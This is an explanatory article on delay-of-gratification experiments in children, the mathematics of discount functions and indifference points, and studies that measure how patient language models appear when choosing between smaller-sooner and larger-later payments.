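# Delayed gratification and intertemporal choice tests applied to language models

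## Waiting for a larger reward: the experiments and the mathematics of discounting

Delay of gratification means giving up a smaller reward now to get a larger one later. Psychologists have tested it in young children since the 1960s, most famously with marshmallows, and have adapted the tests for apes, crows and parrots. Economists study a similar choice, which they call intertemporal choice, by asking people to choose between payments that differ in both size and delay. From the answers, they calculate how fast a payment loses value the longer it is delayed. Since 2023, researchers have given both kinds of test to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Those results are hard to interpret without knowing the original experiments, because even in children a waiting time reflects several things at once.

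### The marshmallow experiments

Walter Mischel, a psychologist at Stanford University, developed the test with children from the university's Bing Nursery School. In the early version reported in Mischel and Ebbesen's *Attention in Delay of Gratification* (1970), the treats were two animal cookies and five pretzels rather than marshmallows. An experimenter showed them to each of 32 children, most of them four or five years old, and asked which treat the child liked better. He then said he had to leave the room for a while. A child who sat still until he returned on his own could eat the preferred treat. A child who did not want to wait could summon him at any time by eating a small piece of pretzel, but would then get only the other treat. The experimenter practised this signal with each child beforehand and asked three questions to check that the child understood the bargain. He did not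 say how long he would be gone, but returned after 15 minutes if no signal came.

The experiment varied which treats the children could see while they waited. Mischel and Ebbesen expected the sight of the delayed treat to help by reminding the children what they were waiting for, but they found the opposite. The children waited an average of 1.03 minutes with both treats in view and 11.29 minutes with neither in view. They waited 4.87 minutes with only the delayed treat in view and 5.72 minutes with only the immediate one, a difference well within chance for groups of eight.

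Six of the eight children with no treats in view waited the full 15 minutes. Given the group's average, the other two must have waited only about twenty seconds combined, so hardly any child in the group waited close to the average time. Popular accounts often give a different pair of numbers, 8.9 minutes against 3.09, which come from a follow-up with 24 other children. The follow-up replaced the pretzel signal with a desk bell, because using a snack as the signal confounds the result.

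Two years later, *Cognitive and Attentional Mechanisms in Delay of Gratification* (Mischel, Ebbesen and Zeiss, 1972) introduced the marshmallow, offered alongside a pretzel stick. In the first experiment, both treats stayed in view, and the groups differed in what the children had to do while they waited. Ten children with nothing to do waited less than half a minute on average. Ten who had a toy spring to play with waited 8.59 minutes, and ten whom the experimenter had invited to think about something fun waited 12.12. Another twenty children got the toy or the fun thoughts but had no treat to wait for. None of them stayed 15 minutes, so the longer waits were not simply due to children enjoying the distractions.

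Not every distraction worked. In a second experiment, children who thought about sad things gave in about as soon as children who thought about the treats, while a new group who thought about fun things waited 13.33 minutes. In the third experiment, the researchers hid the treats under a cake tin beneath the table. Children given no further instructions now waited 12.86 minutes. Those encouraged to think about the hidden marshmallow and pretzel waited 0.78 minutes, and none of the eight waited longer than two minutes. The groups were tiny (the 12.86 figure comes from four children), but a twelve-minute gap is large enough to be meaningful despite that. Neither group could see the treats, so the difference must come from what the children were thinking about.

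Mischel and colleagues explained this as frustration, arguing that waiting is more unpleasant when one pays attention to a treat one wants and cannot yet have. A later, better-known account distinguishes "hot" thinking about the treat, such as imagining how the marshmallow would taste, from "cool" thinking, which turns it into something abstract. Early Years TV's *Stanford Marshmallow Test Experiment*, a popular summary, describes a version in which some children imagined the treats as clouds while others concentrated on how appetising they were; the children who used distracting thoughts waited significantly longer. The American Psychological Association's explainer *What You Need to Know about Willpower* explains a lapse of willpower as a hot stimulus overriding the cool system.

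In 1970, Mischel and Ebbesen rejected the idea that the ability to wait is all-or-none. Most of the children they tested could wait, and for how long depended heavily on the conditions in the room. The experiments therefore count against the common reading of the test as a measure of each child's fixed willpower.

### What else a waiting time measures

Eating the first marshmallow early can also be sensible if a child doubts that the second will ever come. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, tested this with 28 children between three and a half and nearly six years old. Before the marshmallow task, each child did an art project with an adult, who offered a choice between using worn crayons now and waiting for better art supplies, and then between using one small sticker now and waiting for nicer ones. The researchers had made the crayon jar and the sticker packet hard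 to open, so every child waited. The adult brought half of the children what she had promised, but she returned to the other half empty-handed, apologised, and suggested using the old crayons or the small sticker instead.

Then the same adult put down one marshmallow and promised two to a child who could wait. Children who had met the reliable adult waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and 9 of the 14 lasted the full 15 minutes. Children who had met the unreliable adult waited 3 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and 1 of the 14 lasted the full time. The researchers had assigned children to the groups at random, so a difference in self-control is unlikely to explain the nine-minute gap. They also measured smiling and fidgeting at the start of the wait to check for a difference in mood, and found no systematic one. Kidd and colleagues claim that an observer cannot tell from a short wait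 alone whether a child lacked self-control or trust.

A later experiment, reported in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Children waited an average of 734 seconds in a baseline condition, and 535 or 394 seconds in two conditions where an adult had failed to keep commitments.

Beliefs about time matter as well as beliefs about people. In Mischel's procedure, the child does not know when the experimenter will return. McGuire and Kable argue in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* that under this kind of uncertainty, it can be rational to wait for a while and then stop. For example, someone waiting for a reply to an email may expect it soon during the first hour, but after two weeks of silence, their best guess about the remaining wait is much longer. When the expected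 remaining wait grows with the time already spent waiting, giving up is not necessarily a failure of self-control. This justification does not apply if the length of the wait is known from the beginning.

The test is famous mostly for what later studies found about the children. Mischel's group traced some of them as teenagers and found that those who had waited longer at preschool age tended to score higher on the SAT, the American college admission exam. The correlations were 0.57 for mathematics and 0.42 for the verbal part, in a sample of 35 from the Stanford community. Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, tested this link in 918 children from a study that had recruited families at ten sites across the United States. They concentrated on the 552 whose mothers had not completed college, partly because 68 percent of the other children reached the seven-minute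 limit and so had the same recorded waiting time.

In this group, a child who waited one standard deviation longer at age four scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on reading and mathematics tests at 15. The link fell to 0.08 when Watts and colleagues controlled for the child's background, including family income, the mother's education, the quality of the home and the child's early cognitive scores. It fell to 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they also controlled for the child's skills and behaviour at age four. Waiting time had almost no link to the behavioural problems that mothers reported at 15, even before controls.

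The association that remained after controlling for background came mostly from the children who waited least. Nearly a quarter of the children gave in within 20 seconds, and they did worse at age 15. Among the rest, with the same controls, those who had waited a minute did about as well as those who had waited the full seven. The test seems to separate children who can stop themselves at all from those who cannot, more than it measures degrees of patience.

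If self-control at age four consists partly of attention and memory, the strictest set of controls removes some of what is being studied, because it holds related abilities constant. Watts and colleagues offer that model as a guide to the narrower question of what a programme might achieve if it taught children only tricks for waiting. In *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions*, Michaelson and Munakata (2020) reanalysed the same data under a preregistered plan. Using the analytic approach of the original studies, they found significant links for three of the five outcomes they tested. Because both papers use the same data, their disagreement must come from choices about samples, outcomes and controls. Neither paper supports the old view that a few minutes alone with a marshmallow reveal a great deal about a child's later life.

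### From waiting to choosing

Mischel and Ebbesen noted in 1970 that psychologists knew something about which rewards children prefer but very little about how a child gets through the wait after choosing the later one. Researchers who study animals now classify tests by this distinction (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019, *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*). Delay choice is a single decision, made at the start, between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Delay maintenance is sticking to the decision to wait while the smaller reward stays available.

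The marshmallow test measures delay maintenance, because the child can ring the bell and stop waiting at any moment. A question such as "would you prefer $60 today or $100 in ten days?" measures delay choice. It leaves out the empty room and the temptation, but it allows exact measurement.

That measurement assumes that a delayed reward has a present value, which is the amount available now that the chooser would value equally. Discounting, the loss of present value with delay, can be reasonable. Miller and colleagues list several reasons for it in animals: waiting takes time from other activities, the food may be gone before the animal can collect it, a rival may get there first, or a predator may attack. Similar reasons apply to money. If a promised payment has a 1 percent chance of falling through each day, the chance that it survives ten days is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A cautious person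 will value the promise less because of that risk, even if they are not impatient in the ordinary sense.

### Three discount functions

A discount function describes how much a reward's present value falls as its delay grows. Here, *A* is the amount of the reward, *D* is its delay in days and *V* is its present value. Most studies of people and of models use one or more of three functions.

The exponential function is

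V = A × δ^D

where δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1. Every day of delay removes the same fraction of the value, whether it is the first day or the hundredth. The payment with a constant 1 percent daily risk is an example, with δ = 0.99.

The hyperbolic function is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where *k* is the discount rate, the steepness of the curve; a higher *k* means less patience. Here early days cost more than late ones. With *k* = 0.1 per day, the first day of delay removes about 9 percent of the value, while the step from day 30 to day 31 removes about 2.4 percent. Miller and colleagues report that animals' choices fit a falling rate of this kind better than a constant one.

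Economists often use a third function, the quasi-hyperbolic, which keeps the exponential form and adds a single drop between now and later. A reward available now has a weight of 1, and a reward after a delay of *t* has a weight of

β × δ^t

with β (beta) below 1 for most people. β captures present bias, the extra weight on rewards available now beyond steady discounting. If β equals 1, the function is simply exponential.

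These curves make different predictions about what happens when the same two rewards are both delayed further. Suppose a chooser with a hyperbolic function and *k* = 0.1 per day can have $60 now or $100 in 10 days. The immediate $60 is worth $60 and the $100 is worth 100 / (1 + 0.1 × 10) = $50, so the chooser takes the $60. If both rewards are delayed by another 20 days, the $60 is worth 60 / (1 + 0.1 × 20) = $20 and the $100, now 30 days away, is worth 100 / (1 + 0.1 × 30) = $25, so the chooser prefers to wait for the $100.

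The payments are ten days apart in both cases, and the amounts are the same. Preferring the later reward when both are far off, but the sooner one when it is close, is called a preference reversal. Someone does this when they plan on Monday to save Friday's pay and then spend it on Friday. In this example, the switch comes when the $60 is exactly five days away and each option is worth 40.

Exponential discounting cannot produce this. If both payments move *s* days into the future, the $60 is worth 60 × δ^s and the $100 is worth 100 × δ^(s+10). The ratio of the second value to the first is (100/60) × δ^10, because δ^s cancels. Delaying both payments equally therefore cannot change which is worth more. A chooser with δ of about 0.933 also values $100 in 10 days at $50, and so takes the $60 now. When both payments are moved 20 days later, their values are $15 and $12.50, so the chooser still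 takes the $60.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting also produces the reversal, but for a different reason. When one option is available now, β reduces the value of only the later one, but when both are in the future, β multiplies both values and cancels out of the comparison. The table compares the three functions, with present values in dollars.

| Function | $60 now | $100 in 10 days | $60 in 20 days | $100 in 30 days | Reversal? |
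|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ ≈ 0.933 | 60 | 50 | 15 | 12.50 | No |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 25 | Yes |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 60 | 54.26 | 29.44 | 44.38 | Yes |

A researcher who asks about both pairs of payments on the same day can only infer a reversal from the two answers. Direct evidence that someone changed their mind would require asking the same person again 20 days later. A hyperbolic curve does not prove weakness of will either, because someone who faces a constant but unknown daily risk of losing the payment will also discount at a falling rate. If the payment survives a long delay, the risk was probably small, so each further day seems less of a threat.

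### Indifference points

Nobody can observe a present value directly, so researchers look for the place where a chooser's answer flips. The indifference point is the delayed amount at which a chooser is equally willing to take either option. For the hyperbolic chooser above, $60 now is worth exactly as much as $120 in 10 days, because 120 / (1 + 0.1 × 10) = 60. Turned round, the same formula gives the discount rate from the indifference point:

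k = (A / V − 1) / D

With *A* = 120, *V* = 60 and *D* = 10, this gives 0.1.

Researchers can find the indifference point with a questionnaire that lists choices between $60 now and a larger sum in 10 days. The larger sum rises from $70 to $90, $110, $130 and $150. Our chooser takes the $60 on the first three lines and switches to the delayed payment at $130. The indifference point therefore lies between $110 and $130, and *k* between about 0.083 and 0.117. Researchers usually take a value in the middle. A computer can narrow the range faster by basing each new offer on the last answer. It raises the delayed sum after a refusal and lowers it after an acceptance, in smaller and smaller steps.

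A single indifference point doesn't determine the shape of the discount curve. The figure of $120 at 10 days fits the hyperbolic chooser with *k* = 0.1 and the exponential chooser with δ of about 0.933 equally well. At 30 days, however, the hyperbolic chooser would want $240 in place of $60 now, and the exponential chooser would want $480. A serious questionnaire therefore repeats the list at several delays and fits a curve through the points. To test for present bias, it also includes pairs in which even the sooner payment is in the future.

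The method assumes that the chooser switches only once. Someone who takes the delayed $90, refuses the delayed $110 and takes the delayed $130 has no single indifference point, but a researcher who doesn't check for this can still fit a formula and get a value of *k*. The answers also depend on what the chooser believes about the offer. A person who suspects that the $100 will never arrive looks very impatient, much like the children who had met the unreliable adult.

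### Language models as subjects

A language model is a program that computes what text is likely to follow a given text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The text that a user or researcher supplies is the prompt, and a persona prompt instructs the model to answer as some character, such as a child who craves sweets. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, and in each turn of the loop, called a step, it reads the situation, acts and reads the result. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) gives such agents a marshmallow task, in which the agent answers "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow" at each of up to 20 steps. Normally a prompt describes a delay without making the model wait, so the model can answer within seconds whether the offer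 mentions a day or a decade. Even in the agent's loop, a minute of waiting is one more step on a counter.

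## Money now or more money later: the discount rates that models report

In most tests of patience in language models, researchers give the model a questionnaire of choices between less money sooner and more money later, then calculate a discount rate from its answers. The model doesn't act in a loop or wait for anything. The first studies, in 2023, found models far less patient than people, but by 2026 researchers were reporting models several times more patient than people. Over those years the models changed, but so did the questions and the groups of people they were compared with.

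### Early models: sooner at almost any price

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one. They told each model to act as a survey participant who earns "tokens", which avoided differences between national currencies. The sooner payment was always 1,000 tokens in one month. The later payment came one to 36 months after that and added interest at one of seven yearly rates from 5 to 200 percent. The smallest later payment was 1,004 tokens for one extra month, and the largest was 27,000 tokens for three extra years. Because the sooner payment was also in the future, present bias should not affect the answers.

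A chat model may refuse to choose between money now and more money later, saying that it has no preferences. Goli and Singh got around this by writing the model's first reply themselves, so that every conversation began with the model apparently agreeing to take part. They asked only one question per conversation, and in half of the trials they listed the sooner option first. They ran the test in 22 languages, repeating each question 100 times with GPT-3.5 and ten times with GPT-4, which was about 30 times as expensive to run.

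GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22 percent of the time, and the interest rate made no difference. It was about as likely to wait for 5 percent a year as for 200 percent. Goli and Singh call these preferences lexicographic, meaning that the model compares the dates first and considers the amounts only if the dates are equal. GPT-3.5 did respond to the amounts when both rewards arrived at the same time. The label is slightly too strong, since a strict ranking by date would never select the later reward. Still, a chooser that ignores the amounts when the dates differ has no indifference point, and so no discount rate. Calling GPT-3.5 impatient is misleading because it suggests that the model was weighing the money against the delay.

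GPT-4 chose the later reward even less often, 16 percent of the time, but it did so more often when the interest was higher. That allowed Goli and Singh to estimate a discount rate. They assumed exponential discounting with some randomness in the answers:

P(sooner) = V_s^(1/μ) / (V_s^(1/μ) + V_l^(1/μ))

Here V_s and V_l are the present values of the sooner and the later reward, and μ (mu) measures the noise. When μ is close to 0, the chooser almost always takes the option with the higher present value, and as μ grows, the choice becomes closer to random. Researchers fit μ along with the discount rate so that they don't mistake erratic answers for impatience.

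When the questions were in English and the rewards in dollars, the estimated discount rate was 119 percent a year. At that rate, $2,000 paid a year after the sooner date is worth only $914 on the sooner date, less than $1,000 paid then. The human studies that Goli and Singh cite for comparison found rates between 4 and 30 percent. With rewards in Danish kroner, GPT-4's rate was 129 percent, compared with 25 to 28 percent for Danes. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step and explain itself before choosing raised the share of later rewards it chose from 16 to 34.5 percent. Its discount rates moved closer to the human ones but still exceeded 100 percent in many languages.

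The comparison across languages tested an idea from economics. Earlier research had found that speakers of languages that allow the present tense for future events, such as German and Mandarin, save and plan more than speakers of languages that mark the future, such as English. GPT-4 showed the same pattern. Its estimated discount rate was between 172 and 195 percent in the first group of languages and between 195 and 221 percent in the second. When it reasoned step by step, the two intervals overlapped (121 to 137 percent and 130 to 147 percent).

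This is weak evidence that grammar affects the models' choices. The differences between individual languages were much larger than the difference between the groups. For example, GPT-4 chose the later reward 29 percent of the time in Malay and 4.9 percent in Russian. The ranking of the languages also changed considerably with the model and with how the question was asked. Some of the variation may come from the translations, which were produced by a separate copy of GPT.

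Goli and Singh concluded that such models are poor substitutes for human survey participants but may help generate hypotheses. For instance, GPT-4's explanations focused more on risk and uncertainty as the delay between the two payments grew, which suggests one reason people's discount rates vary with the delay.

### The shape of the curve and its steepness

A discount rate summarises a whole curve in one number. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured the shape of that curve. Models chose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after a delay of 1 to 60 months. At each delay, the researchers fitted an S-shaped (logistic) function to the choices to find the indifference point, the multiple at which a model is equally likely to choose either payment. The reciprocal of that multiple is the present value of a delayed dollar. For example, if a model is indifferent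 between $1,000 now and $2,000 in 12 months, a dollar in 12 months is worth 50 cents now. Plotting these present values against the delay gives the discount curve.

They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic function to each curve and measured the average error. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the hyperbola followed the curve closely and the exponential fitted badly. As models got larger, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential fitted worse.

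Mazeika and colleagues point out that people also discount hyperbolically, but they offer no mechanism. Larger models may just be better at reproducing how people write about money and delay. Another possibility is that the models use simple interest. Suppose a chooser wants 2 percent of the original sum for each month of delay, without compounding. To give up $1,000 now, this chooser needs 1,000 × (1 + 0.02*n*) dollars in *n* months. A dollar received in *n* months is therefore worth 1 / (1 + 0.02*n*) dollars now, which is a hyperbola with *k* = 0.02 per month. A model that used simple interest would produce this curve without anything resembling human temptation.

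A hyperbola can be shallow or extremely steep depending on *k*, so the hyperbolic shape alone doesn't support Mazeika and colleagues' stronger conclusion that larger models "place considerable weight on future value". With *k* = 1 per month, a hyperbolic chooser values $1,000 in 60 months at $16 now. An exponential chooser who discounts by 1 percent a month values the same payment at $547, and values delayed money more than the hyperbolic chooser does for delays of up to about 53 years.

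The inference is partly right, because a hyperbola flattens out. If a hyperbolic and an exponential chooser both value a payment at half its amount when it is one year away, then at five years the hyperbolic chooser values it at 17 percent and the exponential chooser at 3 percent. But this comparison assumes that both discount the first year equally, and the better fit of the hyperbola gives no reason to think that large and small models do. Comparing how steeply the models discount requires the fitted values of *k*.

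The trend with model size also needs some caution, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded every model whose answers gave no consistent curve from the main analysis. If most of the excluded models were small, the trend compares the large models with an unusual minority of small ones.

### Comparisons with people

Instead of offering fixed choices, a researcher can ask for the indifference point outright. Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, gave seven models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek questions from a survey that other researchers had run in 53 countries. Two of the questions ask what payment in one year, and what payment in ten years, would be as attractive as $100 now. Call these answers *X* and *Y*. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting,

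100 = β × δ × *X* and 100 = β × δ^10 × *Y*

Dividing one equation by the other removes β and gives δ = (*X* / *Y*)^(1/9). The first equation then gives β. Erdem and Ashok asked each model 100 times and used its median answers.

Erdem and Ashok report that the models have a higher β and δ than almost all the countries, meaning less present bias and more long-run patience. For four of the seven models, they report a δ above 1, which would mean valuing money more the later it comes. They take this as a sign that the models lack coherent reasoning.

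The paper's own table conflicts with its second finding, that the median δ is above 1. The models' median answers are between $100 and $110 for one year and between $150 and $310 for ten years. The highest δ these answers allow is (110/150)^(1/9), or about 0.97, from pairing $110 with $150. For δ to exceed 1, a model would have to ask for less money in ten years than in one. A median δ above 1 could fit these figures only if the one-year and ten-year answers were oddly mismatched from run to run, and a calculation error seems more likely. The δ results therefore give little support to the claim of incoherence.

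The models' median answer was $105 for one year and $259 for ten. Five percent interest on $100 gives $105 after a year, and 10 percent compounded over ten years gives $259.37. The highest ten-year answer, $310, corresponds to 12 percent. These look very much like answers to a compound-interest exercise, even though the survey tells respondents that they don't need to calculate anything.

Across all 60 respondents in the table (the 53 countries and the seven models), the median answers were $200 for a one-year delay and $1,000 for a ten-year delay. These correspond to a β of about 0.60 and a δ of about 0.84, a clear present bias. The models' middle answers give a β of 1.05 and a δ of 0.90. The average yearly rate implied by the models' answers rises from 5 percent over one year to 10 percent over ten, whereas under hyperbolic discounting, and in the human answers, that rate falls as the delay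 grows.

One claim that language models are patient comes from the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, a standard psychological test that Kris Kirby and colleagues published in 1999. It has 27 choices, such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days, and Kirby's team used it to compare heroin patients with people who did not use heroin. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave it to two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and to a Gemini and a Claude model. The table adds the present value of $100 in 30 days, which is 100 / (1 + 30*k*).

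| Respondent | *k* per day | $100 in 30 days is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini, Claude | 0.0016 | $95.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93.02 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | $71.94 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $57.14 |

By this measure, the models discount five to eight times less steeply than the human controls. When the two Qwen models were prompted to answer as a heroin patient, *k* rose by a factor of about 1.6 in both, close to the factor of 1.9 between the two human groups.

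Three different models got exactly the same score because the questions test only a few values of *k*. The 27 questions form three sets of nine, for small, medium and large delayed payments, and each set uses roughly the same nine values, spaced by a factor of about 2.5. The choice between $54 today and $55 in 117 days separates people with a *k* above 0.00016 from those below it. The choices between $20 today and $55 in a week, and between $31 today and $85 in a week, do the same at 0.25.

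The questionnaire can therefore only place a respondent's discount rate between two adjacent values on a short scale. The usual score is the geometric mean of those two values, which for 0.0010 and 0.0025 is 0.0016. Qwen3-4B differs from the other three models by less than one step on this scale, and one or two answers could account for that. The gap between models and people is about two steps, so the coarseness of the scale doesn't explain it.

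Memorisation is a more serious problem. Researchers have reprinted the 27 items in papers and scoring guides for more than 25 years, so the items are very probably in the models' training data, along with the finding that steep discounting correlates with addiction. The items have no official correct answers, but a model could have learned which answers a sensible person gives.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran a version in which they kept each item's immediate payment and delay but varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model's answer flipped. Qwen3-4B's answer flipped on 26 of the 27 items, and its median *k* was 0.018, seven times its questionnaire score and higher than that of the human controls. Qwen3-8B's answer flipped on only 8 items, with a median *k* of 0.057. $100 in 30 days is worth $65 now at the first rate and $37 at the second.

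The extreme patience disappeared when the amounts differed from the published ones. Familiarity with the published questions could explain this, and so could inconsistent answering, which certainly played some part. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to reason before it answered, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week and mentioned inflation. Qwen3-8B, reasoning as a heroin patient, chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 original questions, often because waiting would help its recovery. It once preferred $54 in 117 days to $54 today. The low values of *k* come from four models answering one well-known questionnaire, so they are weak evidence that models in general are more patient than people.

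### Choosing on a user's behalf

A model used as an assistant will more often choose for someone else than for itself. The patience test in *EconEvals*, by Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), takes this as its starting point. The prompt tells the model that it is choosing for a user between $100 right now and a larger sum later, and asks it to explain its reasoning. The test covers four horizons:

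| Delay | Later payment | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100.10 to $105 | $0.10 |
| 6 months | $100.50 to $115 | $0.50 |
| 1 year | $101 to $120 | $1 |
| 5 years | $111 to $250 | $1 |

That makes 240 different offers. The researchers repeated each one 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half the repetitions, for 4,800 choices per model.

A perfectly consistent chooser with a fixed interest rate would refuse every offer below some amount and accept every offer above it, so a graph of its acceptances against the amount offered would show a single step. Fish and colleagues drew that step for every rate from 0 to 20 percent, in increments of 0.1, and found the one closest to the model's actual choices. They took that step's rate as the model's implied yearly interest rate.

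They computed two further scores to check whether this rate is meaningful. The reliability score is 1 minus the average distance between the model's choices and the step that best fits them. A perfectly consistent model scores 1, but a model that chose at random would still score about 0.5, because accepting half of all offers puts it 0.5 away from any step. A score of 0.80 therefore shows less consistency than it seems to.

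The competency score is the share of correct choices the model makes when it is given a rate to apply. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the model that the user wanted decisions consistent with a particular interest rate, from 1 to 20 percent, compounded continuously. They then tested the two offers just below the correct cutoff and the two just above it. At 5 percent, $100 grows to $105.13 in a year, so the model should refuse $104 and $105 and accept $106 and $107.

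Earlier studies had run similar checks. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen et al., 2023) tested whether one set of preferences could explain all of GPT's choices, a standard economic criterion for consistency. Ross and colleagues (2024) compared the intertemporal choices of models with those of people, and interpreted a model's answers only if it passed a competence test. One of their criteria was monotonicity, which in a delay choice means that raising the later payment must never make the model less willing to wait. Such a test is useful for a model like GPT-3.5, because any discount rate fitted to its answers would have been meaningless.

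Fish and colleagues tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025:

| Model | Implied yearly rate | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
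| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | not tested | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Every model that took the competency test could apply a stated rate almost without error. Newer models tended to be more reliable. The implied rates also changed little when Fish and colleagues repeated the test on six models, giving the user one of 36 names. The choice of model accounted for 97.9 percent of the variation in the rates, and the name had no significant effect, although Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave somewhat different answers for men's and women's names. Changing only the user's name is a very mild test, however.

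Fish and colleagues conclude that the models have coherent intertemporal preferences. Most of the models do follow a fairly consistent rule, but it may have little to do with patience. Rates of 4 to 7 percent are close to what people can earn on ordinary savings and investments. A financial adviser would recommend the delayed payment to a user with some savings whenever it pays more than the savings do. Even an impatient user could follow this advice, because they could spend $100 from savings today and replace it later. A model that gives this advice is estimating a market return. The competency test shows that models can apply such a rate when the prompt provides one, and they may supply a plausible rate of their own when it doesn't.

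*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) moves closer to ordinary use, with prompts in which a user describes an offer of money now or later and asks which to choose. It combines eight ratios between the two payments with 12 delays and multiplies both payments by eight different factors, for 768 answers per condition. The scaling is useful because all three standard discount functions predict the same choice between $10 now and $20 later as between $1,000 now and $2,000 later. A model that answers the two differently is therefore responding to the size of the sums as well as their ratio.

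Other studies measure how much money a model requires before it accepts a wait on a user's behalf. In *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025), the model manages appointments for a user who has just arrived at one. It must accept or decline an offer to refund part of the price if the user spends some time in a waiting room. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) fixed the wait at 60 minutes and told the model which of 193 countries the user was in. They offered between $1 and $25 and calculated the amount at which each of five models switched from "No" to "Yes". The table shows averages over three wordings of the prompt.

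| Model | Users in Africa | Users in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 |

Some of these averages hide large variation. Under one of the three wordings, Mistral Large 3 gave the maximum of $25 for all 193 countries. Answers from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro varied much less.

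These amounts mainly measure the value of the time spent waiting, because no plausible discount rate would noticeably reduce a payment that is an hour away. For the two steady models, average income in the user's country explained more than 80 percent of the variation between countries, whereas a patience score based on surveys of people explained less than 30 percent. The models seem to be estimating what the user could earn in an hour. This is a defensible way to price a wait, but it means that an assistant would accept much less money for an hour's wait if the user lived in a poor country. Suh's 2025 dissertation, *Heuristics, Biases, and Preferences of AI*, argues that businesses and regulators need to know how AI systems weigh time and risk before relying on them. Suh and Atlas returned to the subject in a 2026 article, *Time and Risk Preferences among Generative AI Systems*.

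### Why later models look more patient

Goli and Singh called GPT-4 much less patient than people, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues called their models extremely patient. The two studies use different formulas and different human benchmarks, so the next table converts each study's figures into the present value of $100 received in six months.

| Study | Chooser | Published figure | $100 in six months |
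|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | GPT-4, in dollars | 119% a year | $68 |
| Goli and Singh | People, in dollar studies they cite | 4 to 30% a year | $88 to $98 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | *k* = 0.0025 a day | $69 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Gemini, Claude | *k* = 0.0016 a day | $78 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Human controls | *k* = 0.013 a day | $30 |
| Fish and colleagues | 16 models, for a user | 3.8 to 11.4% a year | $95 to $98 |

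The choices of the "impatient" GPT-4 and the "extremely patient" Qwen3-4B imply almost the same value for the delayed payment. The labels differ because the models were compared with different groups of people, and one human benchmark is about three times the other. The Kirby questionnaire uses sums of at most $85, and people tend to discount small sums steeply. Much of the apparent reversal between 2023 and 2026 therefore comes from the choice of comparison group, and the same answers could be called patient or impatient depending on that choice.

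The benchmark doesn't explain the last row. GPT-4 usually refused 100 percent interest in 2023, while all the models Fish and colleagues tested accepted far less. At least three things besides the models changed between the two tests. Goli and Singh asked the model to play a survey participant, while Fish and colleagues asked it to choose for a user, which invites financial advice. In their main prompt, Goli and Singh told the model not to explain its choice, while Fish and colleagues told it to reason first. The rewards also changed from tokens to dollars. In Goli and Singh's data, GPT-4's rate was 119 percent for dollars in English, compared with roughly 200 percent for tokens across English and similar languages, so the currency alone may matter a good deal.

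Reasoning probably accounts for part of the change, since it doubled GPT-4's share of later choices. But it doesn't always make models more patient, and it made Qwen3-4B refuse a twentyfold return within a week. Reasoning seems to increase patience when it is combined with competent arithmetic. GPT-3.5 ignored the interest rate, GPT-4 responded to it weakly, and the models of 2024 and 2025 could apply a stated rate almost perfectly. The compound-interest figures in Erdem and Ashok's table also fit this explanation. A model that treats the question as a calculation will show a discount rate of a few percent a year, and will look very patient compared with people who want the money.

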